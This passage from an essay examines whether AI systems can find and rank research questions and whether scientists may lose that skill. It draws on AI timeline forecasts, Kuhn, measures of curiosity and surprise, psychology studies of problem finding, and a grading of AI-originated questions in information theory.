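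*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

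The estimate surprised the forecasters. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that. In the model runs that matched this speed, the AI systems of September 2026 typically had the taste of a median researcher. But that result comes from fitting a model to the pace of progress, not from watching machines choose experiments. Many of the model's other settings are, by the project's own account, intuitive guesses.

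The forecasts have also moved quickly, though Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in August that theirs had barely changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date, using a model that does not separate taste from engineering.

Even if the forecast for 2027 is right, AI research is an unusually favourable case because its aim, a more capable model, is fixed in advance, its experiments run on computers, and its results can be scored in many ways. A machine that chose experiments brilliantly under these conditions would be good at problem selection, but it might still be unable to pose a question like that of Cohen's historian, who wondered why concert audiences fell silent.

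### Fashion and frameworks

A system trained on citations and prizes learns what scientists approved of, which may only be what was in fashion. Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist, refused to rate AI-generated research ideas for the physicist Mario Krenn, telling him that such ideas would make science "less disruptive, less human and less diverse", Quanta Magazine reports. One reply is that machines need be no worse than people, since doctoral students also learn from what their supervisors and referees approve of. A better reply is that developers can choose what to train on. They could reward questions that everyone ignored at first and valued twenty years later, though there may be too few of these to learn much from.

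The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave a deeper reason for doubt in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that most research takes place within a framework that determines which problems scientists consider worth solving and what counts as a solution. A question that challenges the framework will look confused or unscientific by its standards. Before Newton, people expected a theory of motion to explain what makes bodies attract each other. Newton's theory described the attraction without explaining it, and once physicists had accepted the theory, they dropped the question. Kuhn points out that Einstein's general relativity later answered it. A machine trained to judge questions as physicists did in 1850 would presumably have rated this one as not worth asking.

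Simon made a similar concession. He wrote that a problem solver understands new information by fitting it to ideas it already has, and so tends to keep existing formulations of a problem.

People have the same difficulty. Most mathematicians believed Erdős and never looked for a counterexample. In 2014 Krenn and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard trying to design a quantum experiment, and a program he had written, Melvin, found a design overnight. His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, thought the students had missed it because the design was asymmetric, while the quantum state they wanted was symmetric. Melvin's design broke with the students' habits but stayed within the existing framework of quantum physics. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that it was "very difficult to see" how such programs could produce a shift like Einstein's theory of gravity, though he was optimistic that a machine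 eventually would.

Kuhn's objection is the most convincing, but it applies to only a small part of the human role. He held that revolutions are rare and that scientists spend most of their careers on puzzles that come from their existing framework. If machines could pose all of those puzzles, very few scientists would ever ask a question that a machine could not.

### Whether a machine has to care

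The doctor who noticed fewer chest infections was paying attention partly because she cared about her patients' health. A machine has no stake in the answer, so it may have no reason to notice the anomaly or to keep studying it for years.

Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion want to find out how much this matters. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, published in the journal *Daedalus*, they propose a research programme to study which traits of good scientists artificial scientists also need (Krenn and Champion, 2026). They would define curiosity, surprise and interest in terms that a computer can calculate and that apply to both people and machines.

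Researchers have already built a crude form of curiosity into game-playing agents by rewarding them for actions whose consequences they cannot predict. These agents learned to play many computer games without using the score. A well-known weakness of the method is that an agent may stop in front of a screen of random static, because static is never predictable.

A better definition of surprise helps with this. *Surprisal* measures how unlikely an observation *x* was, as −log₂ *p*(*x*). *Bayesian surprise* measures how far the observation changes your beliefs. For each hypothesis *h*, you multiply its new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then add up the results:

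Σ *p*(*h*|*x*) log₂ [*p*(*h*|*x*) / *p*(*h*)]

Suppose you are 99% sure that a coin is fair and think there is a 1% chance that it has two heads. You toss it ten times.

| Result | Surprisal | Belief that the coin has two heads, afterwards | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTHHHTHTT | 10.0 bits | 0% | 0.01 bits |
| HHHHHHHHHH | 6.5 bits | 91% | 5.6 bits |

The mixed sequence is less likely than the ten heads, but only the ten heads would make anyone examine the coin. Likewise, an agent that sought Bayesian surprise would stop attending to static once it had learned that static is random.

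However, the calculation works only because the two-headed coin was on the list of hypotheses from the start. Someone who had never thought of such a coin would have no belief about it to change. Questions that overturn a framework tend to concern possibilities that nobody has listed, so this kind of curiosity does not answer Kuhn's objection.

Interest is harder to define. Psychologists often describe it as a response to something new and complex that a person still expects to understand. Krenn has collected more than 4,000 ratings of AI-generated ideas from scientists, but he and Champion write that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Machines and people may also differ in what they can understand. Krenn and two colleagues used AI algorithms to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year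 of analysis, the physicists did not understand why the designs worked. If a machine's interest depended on what it could understand itself, it might pose questions that no person would care about.

Krenn and Champion ask whether machines would explore more if they had a limited lifespan, since some scientists work with their own death in mind. They leave open whether emotions like curiosity need a living body. For posing questions, it seems enough that a machine behaves as a curious person would, as KEKADA did when it followed up surprising results without feeling anything.

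A stake motivates people, but it also helps determine what counts as a good answer. Rittel and Webber published the opposite view to Simon's in the same year, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that social policy problems have no definitive description, because a society with many values has no undisputed public good. They thought scientific problems were "tame" by comparison, but deciding which disease to study first is partly a policy question, which supports Kitcher's case for letting the public decide. Krenn and Champion likewise expect people to keep setting the grand directions and allocating resources, even if artificial scientists succeed.

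### What would confirm or refute the view

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed development, the November forecast will have been wrong. Simon's argument may still be right in that case, because it gives no date.

A fairer test would compare machines' choices directly with researchers'. For a year, an AI company could let agents decide how to spend half of its experimental computing power and researchers the other half, then compare what it learned from each. Outside AI research, a system could get a field and a budget but no topic. Specialists would decide which questions to pursue without knowing where they came from, and others would judge the results several years later. If the machine's questions did as well as those of leading scientists in several fields, including fields with no score to aim for, the view would be largely confirmed. Meeting Kuhn's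 objection would also require a model trained only on physics from before 1905 to ask, without a hint, whether two events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all.

The view would be hard to defend if machines kept getting much better at solving problems but hardly improved at choosing them. Simon held that both rely on the same mechanisms, so he would have expected them to improve together. If the gap persisted through several generations of models, even after developers had trained them on records of which questions had led to useful results, that would suggest that posing questions requires something he left out.

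## The view that people will lose the skill of asking

The first two views compare machines with scientists as they are today. The third view is that scientists will get worse at asking questions, because they learned to ask them by doing the work that machines are now taking over. People could then lose their lead over machines even if machines never got better at asking questions.

The argument has four premises:

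- People learn to ask good questions by trying to answer questions and failing.
- AI takes over those attempts.
- Nothing else gives people the same practice.
- A skill fades when people stop using it.

If all of this is true, working scientists will gradually lose their skill at asking questions (*deskilling*), and newcomers will never acquire it (*unformed skill*). The prediction about newcomers would hold even if skills never faded.

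### Learning to ask by failing to answer

In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces always seemed to be 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians who tried to prove this found exceptions. A square picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. That exception suggests a more interesting question than the original, which is how a hole changes the result.

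*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) cites the history of Euler's formula as a case where failures changed what mathematicians investigated next. A machine could in seconds produce a counterexample such as a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame. But someone who had spent a month on a proof would also know which step fails because of the hole, and that is a good clue to what to ask next.

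Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes an apprenticeship in which doctoral students solve problems, learn from failed attempts and gradually become able to tell an interesting conjecture from a dull one. He argues that nobody can judge what is worth pursuing in a field without a good technical command of it. He also admits that some of the struggle is wasted time.

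*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) makes the same point about other sciences. A junior researcher who lets AI survey the literature may not develop a feel for the field, and one who lets it plan experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive. For example, a young doctor who has never planned a trial might not think to ask whether the patients on the blood-pressure drug had fewer chest infections simply because they were younger.

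### Whether anything else gives the same practice

AI can make many of the attempts that students used to make. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, reports that the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Supervisors often start a doctoral student on a fairly gentle problem, and Gowers worried that this would no longer work if models could solve such problems. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that many undergraduates already turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework, getting correct answers but developing less skill and intuition.

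The premise that nothing else gives the same practice is much weaker, because AI might provide practice of its own. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) writes that mathematics students can now test an intuition in an afternoon instead of over several months, so they can find out much sooner that they asked the wrong question. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, notes that feedback from AI can help people take on tasks that would otherwise be too difficult.

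Whether people lose the skill of asking depends largely on how failed attempts teach it. If students learn by discovering that a question was bad, a student with an AI system could have fifty such lessons in the time her supervisor had one. But she may not learn the skill at all if it comes from the month spent finding out why a question was bad. Koberda leaves open whether AI offers a shortcut to good judgement, and nobody has yet trained a generation of scientists with it.

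### What the people who make the argument claim

Few writers state the whole argument, and several who seem to support it are worried about something else. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* comes close when it warns, in a single sentence, that scientists who hand problem solving to AI and keep problem finding for themselves might lose the expertise that problem finding requires. The paper gives no evidence for this, and it also considers an arrangement in which AI does only the most routine tasks.

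Collas gives the clearest reason to expect the skill to fade. He argues that mathematicians use their understanding to decide where to look, and gain that understanding by looking. He considers a fear among young mathematicians that their job will shrink to labelling machine-made results as interesting or beautiful. He thinks this would fail, because people who only labelled results would stop exercising the judgement that labelling requires. He does not blame the tool, but sees a danger that institutions will push young researchers towards work that is easy to fund and count but trains no judgement.

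Koberda makes the strongest case about newcomers. He calls it *premature offloading* when a person delegates a task that would have taught them a skill they need, and *productive offloading* when delegation removes drudgery and leaves their competence intact. The same task can be either, depending on who delegates it. A professor who has a machine check forty special cases saves a week, but a first-year student who does the same loses the chance to notice a pattern in the cases. Choosing questions is one of the abilities that Koberda thinks premature offloading puts at risk.

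*Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns of a generation that can operate the tools of science but not question them. The mathematician Daniel Litt goes further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost". Litt was talking about expertise in general, but the skill of asking would presumably be lost with it.

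Other mathematicians worry about training without predicting that people will forget how to ask questions. Klowden and Tao mention the decline of human abilities only as a risk of an extreme scenario, in which people treat thinking as a chore and automate it as fast as possible. Even then, the abilities they worry about are those needed to monitor and understand AI systems. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker reports that colleagues are angry that students use AI to avoid the struggle that teaches persistence, and he quotes Josephine Yu's remark that AI is "burning the ladders" for the next generation. But Baker expects that if AI solves the dozens of problems in his own notebooks, he will find it relatively easy to think of harder ones. In *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026), a guide for students, Aougab urges them to keep struggling with exercises,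 and thinks that earlier software helped mathematicians ask new kinds of questions.

None of these astronomers, philosophers and mathematicians measured anyone's ability to ask questions. They know a lot about how they themselves learned. That is some evidence about how people learned in the past, but much weaker evidence that there is no other way to learn.

### Why the loss would come late

Today's senior scientists trained before AI could do their work for them. Baker, for example, has decades of practice to draw on when he uses AI, and he calls it a fantastic tool for him personally "at this stage in my career". Most scientists like him could truthfully say that AI had not harmed their ability to pose questions, even if it was harming their students' ability to do so.

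The loss of this skill might also be hard to notice. A strong thesis used to be fairly good evidence that its author had technical skill and some judgement. Koberda points out that it no longer is, because a student can now use AI to produce an original theorem without developing either. A department could therefore publish more every year while its students got worse at choosing problems.

In *The Dialectical Theorem*, a published conversation, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) disagree about whether people would notice the loss in time. Kontorovich compares it to the old dispute about whether children who have calculators need to learn their times tables. He thinks children who skipped them suffered for it, but that such effects take years or decades to show. Koberda replies that a few decades might be long enough to break the continuity of mathematical culture, perhaps for good. Kontorovich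 expects some universities to hold out and do visibly better, so that others follow. This requires people to be able to tell which graduates are better, which is harder when a thesis no longer shows it.

### An illustrative model

A simple model gives an idea of the timing. Suppose that every researcher today can ask good questions, that 4% of researchers retire each year, and that the same number of newcomers replace them. Because AI does the practice work, only a quarter of the newcomers acquire the skill. After *t* years, a share of 0.96^*t* of the workforce trained before AI. The others are newcomers, a quarter of them skilled, so the skilled share is

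0.96^*t* + 0.25 × (1 − 0.96^*t*) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.96^*t*

This falls by only three percentage points in the first year. It reaches about 75% after ten years and 47% after thirty, and slowly approaches 25%.

The people who decide what a field works on would change even later. If it takes fifteen years to become the head of a laboratory, everyone who heads one during the next fifteen years will have trained before AI. By then, the share of the whole workforce that has the skill will have fallen to about 66%.

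None of these numbers comes from data, and the quarter is a pure guess. If AI taught well enough that every newcomer learned the skill, the share would stay at 100%. The model also treats the skill as something a person either has or lacks. It assumes that researchers retire at random, that today's researchers never lose the skill, and that newcomers' chances of learning it stay the same. The table shows the effect of changing each of these three assumptions separately.

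| Assumption | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 47% | 35% |
| Every career lasts exactly 25 years | 70% | 25% | 25% |
| 2% of today's skilled researchers also lose the skill each year | 63% | 34% | 26% |
| Newcomers' chances fall in proportion to the skilled share | 74% | 40% | 22% |

In the last row, newcomers learn the skill of asking from colleagues who already have it. The share is almost the same as in the original model for the first ten years, but then it keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off at a quarter. This is roughly the break that Koberda fears, and nobody could detect it early by watching the total.

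Repair would be slow too. Suppose universities noticed the problem after ten years and then trained every newcomer successfully. A quarter of researchers would already lack the skill, and retirements would take another seventeen years to halve that number unless universities also retrained people in mid-career.

Science may still have enough good questions if the skilled share falls. If a small number of people pose most of the questions that matter, science might manage with a quarter of its present askers, as long as those people were among the quarter who learned the skill. The number of skilled people can also fall while their share stays steady. Koberda reports that Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he fears preparing them for a career that may no longer exist in recognisable form. If everyone did the same, the skilled share would stay at 100% while the number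 of mathematicians fell by 4% a year.

### Calculators, statistical software and telescopes

The best objection is that people have heard similar warnings before. Calculators ended most long division by hand, and Koberda himself counts this as a manual skill that people gave up safely. Computer algebra systems made obsolete many calculations that had once been respectable contributions to mathematics, and Aougab thinks this freed mathematicians to ask different kinds of questions. Telescopes spare astronomers a lot of guesswork and give them new puzzles. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* notes that breakthroughs in the field come from mismatches between theory and new observations.

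Some physicists expect AI to help in the same way. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) says that writing code has become almost synonymous with a graduate student's work in particle physics. If agents write the code, students could spend more time developing physical intuition and learning to ask good questions. They would still have to understand the code and check what the agents did.

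People who hold this view reply that earlier tools took over single steps, while an AI research agent can take over the whole attempt. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and can notice when the answer makes no sense. An agent can choose the method, run it, notice the nonsense, try something else and hand her a finished result. Klowden and Tao write that past technologies mostly affected secondary parts of their profession, such as communicating results, whereas AI can automate much of the creative process. Hadari and Koberda argue that AI differs from earlier tools because it can do the tasks through which past experts learned.

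Statistical software takes over only a few steps of research, but even that can cause trouble. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) discusses a method that social scientists use to estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes where it applied with changes where it did not. The comparison is valid only if both places would have changed in parallel without the policy. The paper argues that a student who has worked through a difficult case by hand can see when an AI system tests this assumption wrongly, but a student who only knows how to run the software cannot. Doubting the assumption is a way of asking a question, so software can lead its users to ask fewer questions, though it can also lead them to ask more.

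The history of computer algebra also offers limited reassurance that people will keep their skills when they use AI. Aougab points out that universities went on teaching students to solve integrals by hand after software could do it. Mathematicians therefore gained the tool without giving up the practice, so we can't infer from their experience what would have happened if they had stopped practicing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) proposes a similar policy for AI, "fundamentals first, delegation later", which would require students to show basic competence before using agents.

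Klowden and Tao offer chess as a hopeful precedent, because people still play it and train with the programs that beat them. But competitive players have to make their own moves, so they can't avoid the practice. Scientists have no such rule, and a young researcher who insists on making her own attempts may lose a job to one who doesn't. Chess players are also given their problem, so we can learn little from chess about whether people would keep finding new ones.

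The reply to the objection is therefore right about what agents can do, but doesn't show that people will use them that way. A researcher can ask an agent for one step, as she would a calculator, or for a whole project. The argument that people will lose the skill of asking is most convincing for students who delegate whole projects from the start, and least convincing for experienced scientists who use AI to get through more of their own ideas.

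Evidence can test two of the argument's premises fairly directly. The first is that learning to ask good questions depends on practice at solving problems. If people can learn to find good problems without much of that practice, the argument fails for both newcomers and experts, and the physicists' plan to teach asking directly looks sensible. The second is that skills fade without use. If they don't, today's scientists can delegate as much as they like and still ask good questions, though their students might never learn how.

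## Is finding a problem a different skill from solving one?

Psychologists have studied problem finding since the 1960s, but much less than problem solving. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, searched four databases for titles published between 1950 and 2015 and found 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding. Most research on problem finding concerns schoolchildren, students or artists at a single point in their lives, so the evidence on whether people can keep asking good questions after they stop answering them is indirect.

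### An experiment with art students

The best-known study began in 1963 at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, where the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi wanted to know how artists arrive at something to draw. In *Encontrar problemas y creatividad* (1984), a Spanish translation of part of their book *The Creative Vision* (1976), they distinguish *presented* problems, such as a pupil's assignment to work out the area of a rectangle, from *discovered* ones, such as the problem a painter has to find when starting with a blank canvas.

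Thirty-one students came one at a time to a studio with an empty table and a table holding 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them. Sawyer writes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that they had an hour, though the instruction quoted in HKU's *Problem finding in art* seems to set no time limit. About half chose quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the session developing it. The others turned objects over, rearranged them, erased what they had drawn and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

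An observer recorded how the students handled and chose objects for their drawings. Students scored higher for problem finding if they handled more objects, examined them more closely and chose ones that few others used. Art critics then judged the drawings and found those by students with higher problem-finding scores more original and more appealing.

Abdulla lists correlations of .13 to .54 between problem finding and creativity for the 1971 paper that first reported these results. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The study had only 31 students, so even the highest correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of .23 to .75.

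Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, sales and museum purchases. Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, reports that the problem finders were far more successful. Of the 11 students with the lowest problem-finding scores, eight had given up art. But Freeman (1994), in *The Artists Project*, notes that a career in art also took other qualities, and that gregarious people and those who could stand the pressure fared better.

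These were a few students at one school, and the critics and galleries of the 1960s prized novelty. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and reported a negative relationship between formulating a problem and solving it. The correlations Abdulla lists from their paper range from −.45 to .65, so a sample of this size can produce almost any result.

Everyone in the study could draw, so even a larger sample of artists wouldn't answer the main question, which is whether someone without technical training could find good problems. The results suggest that people with similar training differ in how they look for problems. The students also mixed finding problems with solving them. Those who erased and started again were using failed drawings to find out what they wanted to draw, much as Koberda's doctoral students learn from failed proofs.

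Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi thought that artists' problems came from vague tensions, often about other people, rather than from technique. In their account, the creative work consists of turning such a tension into a definite problem. One artist was building sharp, battery-powered blades that moved around a room, and his interview suggested a link to a father whose influence he found threatening. If they are right, someone could lose a lot of technical skill and still have plenty to ask about. However, the psychologists inferred these tensions from interviews and behaviour, and they could probably have found one in any artist.

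### Forty studies of problem finding and creativity

Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .11 to .32. Squaring that correlation shows that the two share about 5% of their variance.

Many of the studies measured creativity with tests of *divergent thinking*, in which people give as many ideas as they can, for example by naming all the square things they can think of. Others had judges rate a drawing or an essay, or used personality questionnaires. Abdulla's figures show that the average depended less on how creativity was measured than on other features of the studies.

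| Correlations grouped by | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of creativity | .20 (divergent thinking) | .25 (rated products) |
| What scorers counted in the ideas | .15 (variety) | .31 (number) |
| Subject of the problems | .09 (social life) | .36 (writing) |
| Age | .11 (12 to 17) | .30 (6 to 11) |

The differences in the top row are small enough to be chance. Science and mathematics, which matter most here, averaged only .16.

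The individual correlations run from −.50 to .99. The .99 comes from a single study of 2,636 people, and without it the overall average falls to .20. One paper from 1996 supplied 40 of the 196 correlations. An average of such different results is little help in predicting any particular case.

The low average correlation can't show that finding and solving problems are separate skills. The researchers left out problem-solving tests that have one right answer, so the average doesn't measure how finding problems relates to solving them in the ordinary sense. Unreliable tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities corrects for this. If both reliabilities were .6, an observed correlation of .22 would imply a true one of about .37.

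The ability to find problems could correlate only weakly with the ability to solve them, even if nobody could find problems without being able to solve them. The psychologist Patricia Arlin argued in the 1970s that everyone who is good at finding problems has already mastered formal reasoning, but that many people who have mastered it are still poor at finding problems. If 50 of 100 students were good solvers, and five of those 50 but none of the others were good finders, the correlation between being a good solver and being a good finder would be only about 0.23.

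| | Good finders | Poor finders |
|---|---|---|
| Good solvers | 5 | 45 |
| Poor solvers | 0 | 50 |

The correlation in this table is only .23. Testing Arlin's claim means looking for people in the bottom left cell. Arlin's own results supported the claim, but Cropper, Meck and Ash repeated her study in 1977 and concluded that problem finding and formal reasoning were unrelated.

### Posing problems in mathematics

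Research on school mathematics compares posing problems with solving them more directly. In *An Analysis of Arithmetic Problem Posing by Middle School Students*, Silver and Cai (1996) gave 509 pupils a short story about three friends who shared the driving on a trip, and asked them to write questions that could be answered from it. The pupils also worked on eight fairly complex problems. Good solvers posed more mathematical questions, and more complex ones, than poor solvers did.

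The link between posing problems and solving them varies in strength. Cai and Hwang found in 2002 that it was much stronger among Chinese pupils than among American ones. Abdulla's list includes a small 2013 study in a Chinese primary school, with correlations between the two from .13 to .80. Such large differences between countries and tests would be surprising if posing and solving were the same skill.

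Pupils in such studies are given a story and told to ask something about it, so the tests measure question formulation more than problem finding. A complex question is also not necessarily a good one, since the answer to a simple one, such as "How far did they drive?", may be the only thing about the trip worth knowing. A pupil who does well at both tasks may simply know more mathematics.

### What a person has to know in order to ask

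At a seminar on computing for beginners, Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman noticed that the beginners asked few questions and the experts dominated the discussion. They suspected that people ask most when they know enough to see what is missing but not enough to fill it in themselves.

*To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) tested this on 60 students who knew nothing about computers. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a text editor and using them to correct short texts. Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, one card at a time, and said their thoughts and questions aloud, but the experimenter never answered. Some students got an easy manual with concrete examples, and others got a hard one that began with abstract explanations. The table gives the average number of questions per student.

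| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Training | 6.5 | 19.1 |

Training cut the number of questions about the easy manual by two-thirds and slightly raised the number about the hard one. Some people talk more than others, so Miyake and Norman adjusted the counts using an earlier task, in which everyone had read deliberately obscure rules for an African board game. After the adjustment, trained students asked significantly more questions about the hard manual than untrained students.

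Their conclusion, that knowing too little is as much of a disadvantage as knowing too much, goes somewhat beyond these numbers, because untrained students still asked 16 questions each about the hard manual. The raw counts show most clearly that people stop asking about what they already understand. The experiment measured how many questions people asked, not how good they were, and another person already knew all the answers. Half an hour of training changed what people asked, but since the training consisted partly of correcting texts, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the practice caused the change.

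Experts also see different things in a problem than novices do. For *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. But the undergraduates grouped problems about the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy.

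To check this, the researchers wrote 20 new problems that mixed objects and physical laws. One pair described the same apparatus and differed only in the final question, which changed the law needed to solve it. An undergraduate sorted the 20 problems mainly by their objects, while a physics professor sorted all but one by the laws the researchers had in mind.

When two experienced physics teachers explained how they chose an approach to a problem, they mentioned features that the text didn't state, such as the absence of external forces. Two undergraduates with top grades in mechanics instead named the objects and terms printed on the page. One of the teachers had her first idea, on average, after reading a fifth of the problem. Chi and colleagues attribute this to "tacit knowledge".

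The sorting task measures how people approach solutions, and no participant posed a question. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh describe sorting as one of several proxies for expertise in problem solving. Still, the task suggests why solving problems might help people pose them. Someone who sees only a block and a slope can ask how fast the block slides, while someone who sees energy being conserved can also ask what happens when it isn't and where else the same reasoning would work.

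### Meno's paradox and Polanyi's answer

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno argues that nobody can look for anything. If you already know it, you have no need to look, and if you don't know it, you won't know what to look for. Petrie (1981), in *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning*, treats this dilemma as the fundamental question about education, because it seems to make learning impossible.

The paradox is easy to resolve for well-structured problems, because we can know how to test an answer before we have one. For example, mathematicians knew exactly what would count as a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, even though nobody knew of one until May 2026.

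Socrates replies to Meno with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says 4, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8. Then he tries 3, which gives 9. He realises that he doesn't know only after failing twice, and then he has something to look for. The correct length is the diagonal of the original square. This is an early argument that people learn what to ask by getting answers wrong, though Socrates asks the questions here.

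The paradox is harder to escape when nobody has stated a problem yet. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that Meno would be right if people could put everything they know into words, because seeing a problem means seeing something hidden, which nobody can yet describe. But people know more than they can tell. You can recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that a scientist similarly senses that some clues belong together before she can say what connects them, and that this sense guides her search.

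The doctor who noticed fewer chest infections had such a sense. She had treated patients like these for years and had a feeling for how many usually fall ill, although she might never have given a number. A new colleague reading the same notes would have seen nothing unusual.

Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. A statistician with ten years of hospital records could work out the expected number of infections, and the physics teachers could name the features they relied on once somebody asked. Polanyi accepted that a scientist's sense of a hidden connection can be mistaken, so feeling that one has found a good problem doesn't prove it. He also believed that apprentices pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside a master, often without either of them noticing. If so, a person who has only ever read finished results may lack the knowledge that good questions come from without realizing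 it.

### How little is known about working scientists

Very few of these studies involved professional researchers. The meta-analysis's science studies include tests in which gifted fifth-graders and ninth-graders formulated hypotheses. The closest exception is a 1994 paper by Susan Rostan, which compared acclaimed artists and scientists with competent but less celebrated colleagues. Abdulla lists correlations from it that range from −.11 to .65. The other evidence about scientists is largely self-report, such as the mathematicians' accounts of how they learned.

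The heads of large laboratories would be good people to study because many of them stopped doing experiments decades ago but still choose questions for a dozen others, which is roughly the position of someone who directs AI research agents. Many of them do it well, which suggests that people can keep asking good questions long after they stop doing hands-on work. But they did years of such work first, and every week their students tell them which experiments failed and why. An experienced researcher whose agents deliver only finished results would not hear about those failures, and a newcomer would also lack the hands-on experience.

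### Three readings, and what each predicts

Finding and solving problems may be two separate skills, as Csikszentmihalyi argued against Simon in the essay *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One* (reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, Csikszentmihalyi, 2014). They may instead be one skill, as Simon's claim that people formulate problems by the same search they use to solve them would suggest. Or they may be separate skills that draw on the same knowledge. These three readings of the evidence lead to different predictions about people who leave all the solving to agents.

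| Reading | Experienced scientist who stops solving | Newcomer who has never solved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | Keeps asking well if she keeps practising asking | Can learn to ask directly |
| One skill | Gets worse at asking as she gets worse at solving | Never learns to ask well |
| Separate skills, shared knowledge | Asks well until her knowledge goes out of date | Can learn to ask if she gets the knowledge some other way |

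The shared-knowledge reading fits the evidence best. If posing and solving problems were one skill, the art students would not have differed so much in how they looked for a problem, and the link between posing and solving should not have been much weaker in America than in China. If they were fully separate skills, it would be hard to explain why good solvers pose more complex questions, or why a short lesson on one text editor changes what people ask about another. But the evidence for the shared-knowledge reading is thin, because it comes from different tasks and different kinds of people, and no study tested the three readings against each other.

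What the shared knowledge consists of also matters. The undergraduates in Chi's study had just completed a course on the relevant laws, but they still sorted problems by the objects in them. In another part of the study, two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they could about types of problem, such as inclined-plane problems. One novice listed the angle, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned the conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with the laws and the conditions under which each applies. People usually learn such conditions by trying a method on problems it doesn't fit.

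An experienced scientist who directs agents could therefore lose touch with her field even if she reads every result, because finished results seldom include the methods that failed. If the shared-knowledge reading is right, she could slow this loss just by studying her agents' failures. If there is only one skill, reading about failures will not help much. An experiment could test which reading is right. For a year, one group of scientists would see only their agents' final results, another would also study the failed attempts, and a third would keep solving some problems by hand. Specialists would then rate the questions each group proposed, without knowing who had asked them.

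## How well do machines find and rank research questions?

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) collected recent results that people had obtained with AI in information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data. They graded each result by where its question came from. The table explains the three grades, using the doctor's blood-pressure drug as an example.

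| Grade | What people supply | What the AI supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-0, human-formulated | A definite problem | Attempts at a solution | The doctor asks whether the drug reduces chest infections in people over sixty |
| F-1, AI-refined | A field, a broad aim or a first question | A subproblem, conjecture or new formulation that changes the direction of the work | The doctor asks how to prevent chest infections, and the AI suggests studying this drug |
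| F-2, AI-originated | Only a broad field | A question, with reasons why it is new and important, before anyone has chosen it | The doctor asks for something worth studying in old people's health, and the AI proposes the question about the drug |

All 24 entries in Tian and Narayanan's table are graded F-0. The grade depends only on the decisive question, not on smaller ones that came up along the way. For example, Vincent Tan used AI to help formulate intermediate lemmas in two papers about a noisy channel that two senders share. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture would also be F-0, although the model posed several of the smaller questions.

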